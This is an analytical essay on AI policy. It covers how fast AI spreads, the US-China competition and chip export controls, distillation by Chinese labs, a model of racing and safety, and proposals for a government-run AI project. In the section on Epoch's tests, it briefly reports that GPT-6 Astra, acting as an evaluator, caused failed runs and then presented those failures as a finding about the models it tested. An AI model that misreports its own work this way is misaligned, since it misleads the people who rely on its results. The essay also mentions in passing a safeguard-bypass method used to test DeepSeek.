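They reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for building models, bans on open-weight models, and export controls. They argue that many organisations already know how to build capable models, that falling costs will keep increasing that number, and that a society which relies on restriction will be unprepared when a model leaks. They admit that releasing open models and dispersing control would help against ordinary misuse but make a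 superintelligence harder to contain, so they recommend these steps cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

### The revision of November 2026

The word "normal" led some readers to think that Narayanan and Kapoor were dismissing AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) later restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation, STABL. They sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. The three writers think many AI company heads attend only to AI's power, while defenders of existing professions and rules attend only to the obstacles. They say STABL will take both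 seriously.

They still hold their central forecast, that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI spreads. Their view of AI that improves itself has changed most. In 2025 they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to leap suddenly, and that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, as an early warning. They describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and in their first test expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

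Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change more than defenders of the status quo do. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

This makes the forecast less reassuring. A government can remove some of the delays the forecast depends on by shortening drug trials or simplifying military purchasing. Governments therefore partly choose how fast AI is adopted, and a state that reorganises before its rivals gains the advantage that Ding describes.

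### Evidence from paid work

The best evidence against a long delay between methods and applications comes from freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as the professionals originally hired to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

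Freelance projects are much closer to real work than a bar exam is, so this result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because a client who hires a freelancer has already written instructions and separated the task from the rest of the business. That makes freelance projects about the easiest kind of paid work to hand over to AI.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 less tidy tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then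 presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch ran a similar test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. That difference supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about benchmarks. But the models failed every task partly because of the test's design. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes each task that AI masters, the test will always consist of tasks that AI fails.

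Epoch's results suggest another reason why AI's economic effects have been slow to appear. A draft that meets 65 percent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so it may save little time. Firms may be waiting for models that are good enough, and adoption could speed up sharply once they have them. If the main obstacle is instead how firms organise their work, better models will help much less. Both explanations fit the slow effects so far about equally well.

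### Uses that need only one adopter

Some uses of a technology matter long before most people adopt it. Britain's Colossus computers helped codebreakers read German high-command messages in 1944, decades before most firms had a computer. An intelligence agency or a criminal with a model that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, can use it without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise around AI. A lab can also use a new model for AI research as soon as it has trained it.

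The most serious objection to using the slow forecast as a guide to national security is that it mainly concerns the civilian economy, and its proponents partly concede this. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because it involves classified capabilities. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony was mainly about economic competition and was less relevant to other ways AI could affect national security.

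The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought that its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI, but argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

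They also argue that restriction gains little time, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather spend money on finding flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. However, they now object less to one kind of restriction, US export controls on chips, which they call "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree.

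Their reply works well for software that a competent team maintains. It works less well for a hospital with an old system that nobody updates, because the hospital has to adopt new defences at the usual slow pace, while attackers can move faster. A delay of a few months could then be worthwhile if defenders use it. According to Stewart, Epoch AI's data showed no rise in cyber incidents after Claude Fable 5 came out, though victims of espionage may not notice it for a long time.

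For AI research, the reply is that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so faster progress in methods alone changes little. This is plausible for a new drug, which still needs trials and a factory, but much less so for a better cyberweapon, which a single agency can deploy without finding customers.

Resilience also depends on governments doing things they often do badly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. They call the federal government's record on resilience underwhelming, and they estimate that defenders have only a few months before a frontier capability becomes widely available.

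## The claim that democracies must stay ahead of China

People who disagree about how fast AI will spread can still agree that the United States should stay ahead of China. The case for this usually combines three claims:

- The United States and China are racing to build the best AI.
- The race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins for good.
- An American lead is good for everyone, including people outside the United States.

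Each of these claims could be true without the others. Two carmakers can compete for decades without either winning permanently, and the winner of a race may use the prize badly. Politicians tend to treat them as one claim. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

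Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most detailed case for an American lead. The company expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" and thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests that one side will win conclusively. Yet it also hopes that the United States can "lock in" a lead, which would then keep growing by attracting allies, customers and talent. Such a lead would be hard to distinguish from a victory. Anthropic's sense of urgency depends on something like this, because in a contest that never ended, a country that fell behind in 2028 could still catch up in 2035.

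### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The argument has six steps:

1. AI powerful enough to transform economies and armed forces will probably exist by 2028.
2. The political system that builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use, and the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression at home and military advantage abroad.
3. Compute matters more than any other input.
4. The United States and its allies have far more compute, and Chinese labs have stayed close only by getting round American restrictions.
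5. If the United States closes those routes now, its models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.
6. A lead that large would also make AI safer, because developers would feel less pressure to rush and Washington would have more influence over Beijing.

Authoritarian rulers need many people to watch and punish everyone else, which limits repression. Anthropic fears AI could remove that limit. The company also expects a government to be able to put a new military ability, such as finding software flaws, into use within weeks.

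Anthropic supports its claim about compute with two figures. One analysis found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimated that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only with tighter US restrictions. Both figures are projections, not counts of what the two countries have now. Mantell and Stewart report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so this ratio doesn't show who uses the compute.

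Anthropic expects the gap in chips to become a gap in methods, since research needs compute too. It says Chinese labs have kept up so far by getting restricted chips and by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The labs get the chips through smugglers or rent them abroad, which was a loophole because US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of generating more than 16 million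 exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The company says countries compete on four fronts: how capable their models are, how well their firms and public bodies adopt them, how much of the world uses their AI, and whether their politics stays stable while the economy changes. It ranks capability first, but concedes that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster and sold them cheaply abroad. This is close to what Jeffrey Ding's history of how technologies spread would suggest.

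In the first scenario American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, most of the world runs on American AI, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American labs release in 2028. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted AI faster, and Huawei and Alibaba run datacentres across much of the developing world. To bring about the first, Anthropic asks the US government to do three things:

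- Tighten controls on chips, chipmaking tools and foreign datacentres, and spend more on enforcing them.
- Punish distillation by Chinese labs, perhaps with a law that makes clear it is illegal, and help American labs share information about it.
- Promote American chips and models abroad.

Anthropic published the paper on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder pointed out. All three requests would also help the company against cheaper Chinese competitors. The claim of a 12-to-24-month lead most needs checking, and Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible".

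### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

Sam Altman had presented the US government with a similar choice in a Washington Post article of July 2024. Either the United States and its allies would lead a global AI that spread the benefits widely, or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option", he wrote (Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, 2024). Altman (2024) predicted that if authoritarian states took the lead, they would force American companies to share their users' data and build new cyberweapons. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world", so his version of the claim does include something like a point at which one side wins.

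Altman proposed better security, many more datacentres and power plants, rules for exports and foreign investment, and international bodies to set norms. He modelled these bodies on organisations such as ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. Anthropic mostly asks for limits on what China can obtain, whereas Altman wanted to build more in the United States, which OpenAI needed anyway. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group described the appeal to national security as a familiar way of seeking state support.

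"Democratic AI" can mean AI made in a democracy, AI that voters control, or AI that many people can use. Altman's argument shifts between these meanings. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their products. Most companies don't ask either, but most don't claim that their products are democratic. OpenAI has also used the word loosely abroad. In 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that preferred to build on "democratic AI rails", and the first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is in effect an absolute monarchy. The partnership does preserve American influence over the technology, which seems to be what "democratic" mostly means in practice.

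### What Chinese officials and companies say

The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In speeches to foreigners, however, Chinese officials emphasise access. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation. On this view, American restrictions are the problem and sharing is the remedy, which suits China because it cannot buy the best chips.

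Beijing's AI+ policy aims to put AI into industry and government. So the two sides are competing, but they may have different goals. American labs mostly describe a race to superintelligence, but it is much less clear that China's leaders think they are in one.

Some Chinese executives say openly that limited access to advanced chips is a problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

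Anthropic suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. The executives who report a chip shortage have motives too, since it gives them an excuse for a weaker model and a reason to ask for state help. But admitting to a shortage doesn't impress investors, and so many executives admit to one that the controls have very probably slowed their companies down.

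### The dispute over selling chips to China

The United States began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

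Programmers write AI code for the chips they have, and most of them use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which doesn't run on Huawei's chips. Nvidia therefore argues that Chinese companies will keep building on American technology if they can buy its chips. Otherwise, it says, Huawei will get a large market to itself, and the money and experience to improve. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim of such sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

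Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, made a milder version of this claim to the Senate. He argued that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Anthropic could agree with nearly all of this, since it also wants the world to run on American AI, but it disagrees with Huang about whether China should be a customer.

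The argument from dependence has two main difficulties. First, China's government began trying to make its own chips years before the controls, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says in EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) that the government still wants its own AI technology. The cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes also dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow that effort. If he is right, China would get the chips without becoming any more dependent. Second, dependence gives Washington power only if it is ready to cut off supply. It has already done so once, so Chinese companies have good reason to prepare for it to happen again.

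Ding, however, warns that export controls may speed up China's own chip industry and push supply chains out of American reach. These harms would build up over many years, so they hardly matter if AI will decide the balance of power by 2028, because Huawei cannot replace Nvidia by then. They matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to have that effect, and a short delay to Chinese labs is then much less useful. Much of the dispute over chips is therefore about how soon AI will affect the balance of power.

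By late 2026, US politics had moved towards Anthropic's position. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access to chips. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese customers from using them remotely, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes's *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lawmakers were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and may have passed some on to China. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

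Nvidia itself made concessions on export controls. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reported that the company would require firms that rent out its chips to verify who and where their users are, and would support efforts in Congress to limit transfers. A scandal over smuggling and Huang's private life prompted these concessions at least as much as any argument about AI did.

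### Whether there are only two futures

Ding criticised Anthropic's paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He thinks the paper's two scenarios present a false choice, because China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world. Americans once expected the internet to make other countries democratic, but it did not do so in China, Russia or Iran. He thinks expecting Chinese AI to spread repression is the same mistake in reverse. He also doubts that AI comes in separate American and Chinese versions, since Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot.

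Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical, and it has a fair answer to comparisons with the internet. The internet could weaken a government only if citizens used it to organise, but AI can do the work of censors and police officers whatever citizens do. However, an American lead wouldn't prevent China from using AI this way. China's government already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and it could automate much more with models a year or two behind the best. A lead therefore matters more for military competition than for repression inside China. Anthropic's scenarios also leave out futures in which the United States is well ahead and things still go badly, for example because its own government misuses AI.

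Ding is more sympathetic to Anthropic's argument about Mythos, which is the best example of a lead mattering right away. Anthropic says that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding finds "some validity" in this because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government, though he notes that it is unclear who the rules cover.

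One of Ding's readers complained that he barely considers that AI might improve very fast by helping to build its successors. METR has since published an estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, which gives the complaint more weight.

### How much Chinese labs depend on distillation

Ding answers Anthropic's claim about distillation only briefly. He warns, following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that rules against distillation could hurt American developers, and he questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books should complain. Both points may be right, but neither shows how much Chinese labs rely on distillation.

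According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Moonshot has answered more directly, saying that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture, not from copying. The article adds that the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved even though Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

A lab can't obtain a new architecture by collecting another model's answers, so Moonshot clearly does real research. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new version as the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, so the architecture can't explain its latest improvement. Another model's answers are also most useful at this later stage of training. Moonshot may have used answers it collected before the defences improved, or it may not have needed any. Outsiders can't tell. Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts shows that someone was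 trying to distil Claude, but it doesn't measure how much the resulting models gained.

### Whether a large lead makes developers more careful

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of the pressure to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

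A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level works out as its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5:

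| Lead over the second team | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 | 20 percent |

The leader with the small lead would like to be safer, but the second team would then take more risks to overtake it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by going just below 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the leader chose 0.2, the second team would gain nothing by overtaking, because winning and losing would both be worth 0.1 to it.

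So far this supports Anthropic. But the lead that matters is over the second team, whoever that is, and in late 2026 the two strongest public models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Holding China back by a year would not widen the gap between them. American labs may be less hostile to one another than to China, which would help, but they compete for the same customers and investors.

The result also requires the teams to know one another's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level depends on that alone. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.4 whether its rival is just behind or far behind. Real labs know something about their rivals' capabilities, since they can test one another's public models but not their private ones.

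Ding quotes Armstrong and colleagues against Anthropic, but the passage he chose is about adding more teams, not the size of the lead. Their model fits better with his argument that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety, which in the model means more enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.1 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would rise to 0.4, instead of the 0.8 it would reach if enmity stayed at 0.5. If the lead and enmity both doubled, the safety level would not rise at all. Ding allows that the controls might be worth the damage to cooperation, but wants Anthropic to admit that damage.

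In the model, the race ends when the first team builds the AI. Anthropic instead expects the contest to continue, so a leader would have to decide repeatedly whether to use its lead to take precautions or to get further ahead. A 12-month lead gives a developer time to be careful, but a company with investors may prefer to use that time to sell more.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the dangerous tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI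 gave it. Moonshot is a partial exception, because it deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, as Maier describes. The Chinese labs' weaker safety record is a reason to prefer that American labs reach dangerous abilities first, but it isn't evidence that American labs would be more careful if they were further ahead.

### How far ahead the United States is

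The measured gap between open-weight and closed models is about three months, and Anthropic's target is four to eight times as long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

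The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They can be used to compare China with the United States only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, although Amazon has no shortage of chips. So part of the gap reflects which companies choose to publish their weights. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed, in which case China is closer than estimated.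 But American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would put China further behind. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

The figures also vary with the date, so people can choose ones that show China catching up or falling behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. In October, Kimi scored 55 on another index, against 58 for the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

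Benchmarks probably also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that they trail closed models by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert likewise thinks that closed models are more useful than open ones with similar scores. Even the largest of these estimates is less than a year, so in this respect the end of 2026 looks more like Anthropic's bad scenario than its good one.

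Lambert was surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more compute their developers have. Anthropic would answer that smuggled chips, rented datacentres and distillation made up the difference. But compute may matter less than Anthropic thinks, at least for a lab using methods that others have already discovered. The November rule should help to show which explanation is right, because if Anthropic is correct and the government enforces the rule, Chinese models trained in 2027 should fall further behind.

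## Proposals for a government-run AI project

A government that wants more than a few months' lead can try to slow its rivals down or take charge of its own country's AI labs. Since 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, a commission that advises Congress, a security consultancy and a left-wing journalist have discussed how the US government might take charge. People tend to call all these proposals nationalisation, but only the journalist's clearly fits the term.

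### How much control the state would take

State control over an AI lab comes in roughly four degrees:

| Degree | Who owns the lab | What the government decides | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Private investors | Which tests a model must pass, and whether the company may release it | Medicines |
| Security requirements | Private investors | Who may work there, and how the company guards its models and datacentres | Companies that do classified work |
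| Joint public-private project | Private investors, working under government contracts | What the lab builds, how fast, and who may use it | The B-29 bomber, which Boeing built for the military |
| Full nationalisation | The state, or private investors who have lost command to it | Everything, including whom the lab employs | France's takeovers of banks and manufacturers in 1982 |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that formal ownership matters less than who holds the model, who may use it and who decides on its release, and that a government can gain much of this power without buying anything. US officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for a time in 2026 without owning any of the company. President Trump said he might seek minority shareholdings in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI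 and Anthropic* (2026), but such a stake need not give the state any say over research.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It starts from his forecast that superintelligence will soon decide which states are powerful, and continues roughly as follows:

1. A private lab can't keep its secrets from a hostile state that makes stealing them a priority. That would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and physical protection of the datacentres, and only a government can provide all of this.
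2. No company head should command such power. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff's help, because AI would already be doing most of their work.
3. Only government has a chain of command with proven checks: a constitution, courts, elected officials, and generals who refuse illegal orders.
4. Regulation is too slow. During an intelligence explosion somebody might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run for safety while China races ahead with a stolen model.
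5. So the government will have to run the development of superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner calls himself a believer in the American private sector who would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry, and says he applied the same view to AGI until he worked at a lab. He also doubts that officials would be competent, but he thinks the alternative to a government-run project is worse.

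His project falls in the third row of the table, close to the fourth. He imagines the labs, the big cloud companies and the government forming a joint venture, in which the companies would work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would be in command, though investors might keep their shares.

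Aschenbrenner's argument about secrets supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws, because a government can vet a company's staff and guard its datacentres without choosing what the company builds. The second row of the table describes this arrangement. His argument about command is stronger, because those security measures would not restrain a chief executive. Private checks also have a poor record. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, and Aschenbrenner says that special governance structures at AI labs collapsed when first tested.

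### Security findings and the official recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, so despite its name the project would be a joint one, with the state as funder and customer.

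Aschenbrenner devoted an earlier chapter to protecting the labs from spies. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year investigating how a whole government project could be set up and secured, and how it could fail. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers, datacentre builders and people who had run cyber operations for states. They also toured datacentres with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses.

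The Harrises concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models, and that executives at some labs shut down calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Many frontier researchers are Chinese nationals, and the Harrises think Beijing can pressure these researchers through their families and finances.

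Most of these witnesses are anonymous, parts of the text are redacted, and many of the insiders came forward because they were already worried about security. So the Harrises' interviews are good evidence that serious people inside the labs were alarmed, but much weaker evidence of how often theft succeeded. One former OpenAI researcher disputed their view that lab executives underestimate spies. He guessed that the executives understood the danger and didn't care, because stronger security would slow them down and the government would barely punish them for weak security.

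Some of the findings also count against a government project. American datacentres rely on Chinese components that could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. A national project would have to buy much of the same equipment, and the Harrises warn that replacing the suppliers would take years. They take no position on whether the government should nationalise the labs or hire them, and say that it could begin many of the security measures they propose without a national project.

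### The case from the left, and Amodei's discomfort

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants full nationalisation and mainly fears the labs' owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he points out that some AI researchers think their own work might kill everyone, while others suspect such warnings are meant to raise share prices. The public can't tell whether the labs are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and he thinks the owners should lose control either way. When readers took this for a bailout, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing.

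Ackerman had worked out the legal side a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. AI companies say they are vital to national security, so he would use a national security law against them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of other customers and direct scarce supplies, but it probably doesn't allow a takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggests restoring that power, and packing the Supreme Court if it resists. His plan also assumes that the AI companies will run out of money and ask for help. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise makes public ownership a condition of a bailout.

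The heads of two AI labs have expressed some sympathy for public control. Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In a CBS interview on 13 September, published as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (CBS News, 2026), Dario Amodei called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology and said that the government and the public needed "to have a stake" (transcribed in Rupar, 2026). Bolt (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that Amodei preferred joint governance to control by the government alone.

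Amodei's proposals are for regulation rather than state ownership, and he followed his remark about a "stake" with a sentence on Anthropic's support for regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous models. This went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November 2025 he was already "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making decisions about AI, Rogelberg (2025) reported. When asked in June 2026 why the government shouldn't take over Anthropic, he answered that he would not have chosen to leave such a technology mainly to the private sector, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*.

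A chief executive risks little by admitting discomfort, and strict rules would leave Amodei in charge of his company. In October Anthropic filed for a share offering that PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described as potentially the largest in history. The offering will make public control harder, because many more people will lose money if the state takes over the company.

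### How well the Manhattan Project comparison fits

Only governments wanted atomic bombs, but AI has many other customers. By May 2026 Anthropic alone was selling AI at a rate of nearly $47 billion a year (Fortune, 2026), so a government project that took over its chips and staff would have to keep serving those customers or cut them off. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI to electricity, steel and computing rather than to the bomb. Armies need all three, but private firms developed and supplied them, and the state was one customer among many. The comparison with the bomb works better for a model that does only military work, such as tracking submarines.

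The US government kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress and even from Vice President Truman, yet Soviet spies still got in. Aschenbrenner doesn't want an AI project to repeat that secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm its main officials. Such a project could hide its latest methods but not much else, since satellites can photograph large datacentres and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best.

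**Private capital already spent.** In 1942 the US government didn't have to buy out an existing bomb industry. The whole project cost it about $2 billion, less than $40 billion in today's money. Half the equity of the top seven AI companies was worth about $2.5 trillion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, so buying all of it would have cost about $5 trillion. The Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and according to a legal analysis in Reason (2026), seizing even half the companies' stock would break that rule. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would be even harder to defend in court. If the AI companies collapsed, as he expects, the price would fall, but the government would then be buying them just when AI looked least like a decisive technology.

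A government AI project would find it harder to recruit researchers than the Manhattan Project did. Many of the best nuclear physicists were refugees from fascism who badly wanted the Allies to win and had few other places to do the work. AI researchers can choose among several rich companies in several countries. Some could not get a security clearance, and others would refuse to work for the Pentagon. This will matter less if AI takes over most of the research, because the project would then depend mainly on chips rather than researchers.

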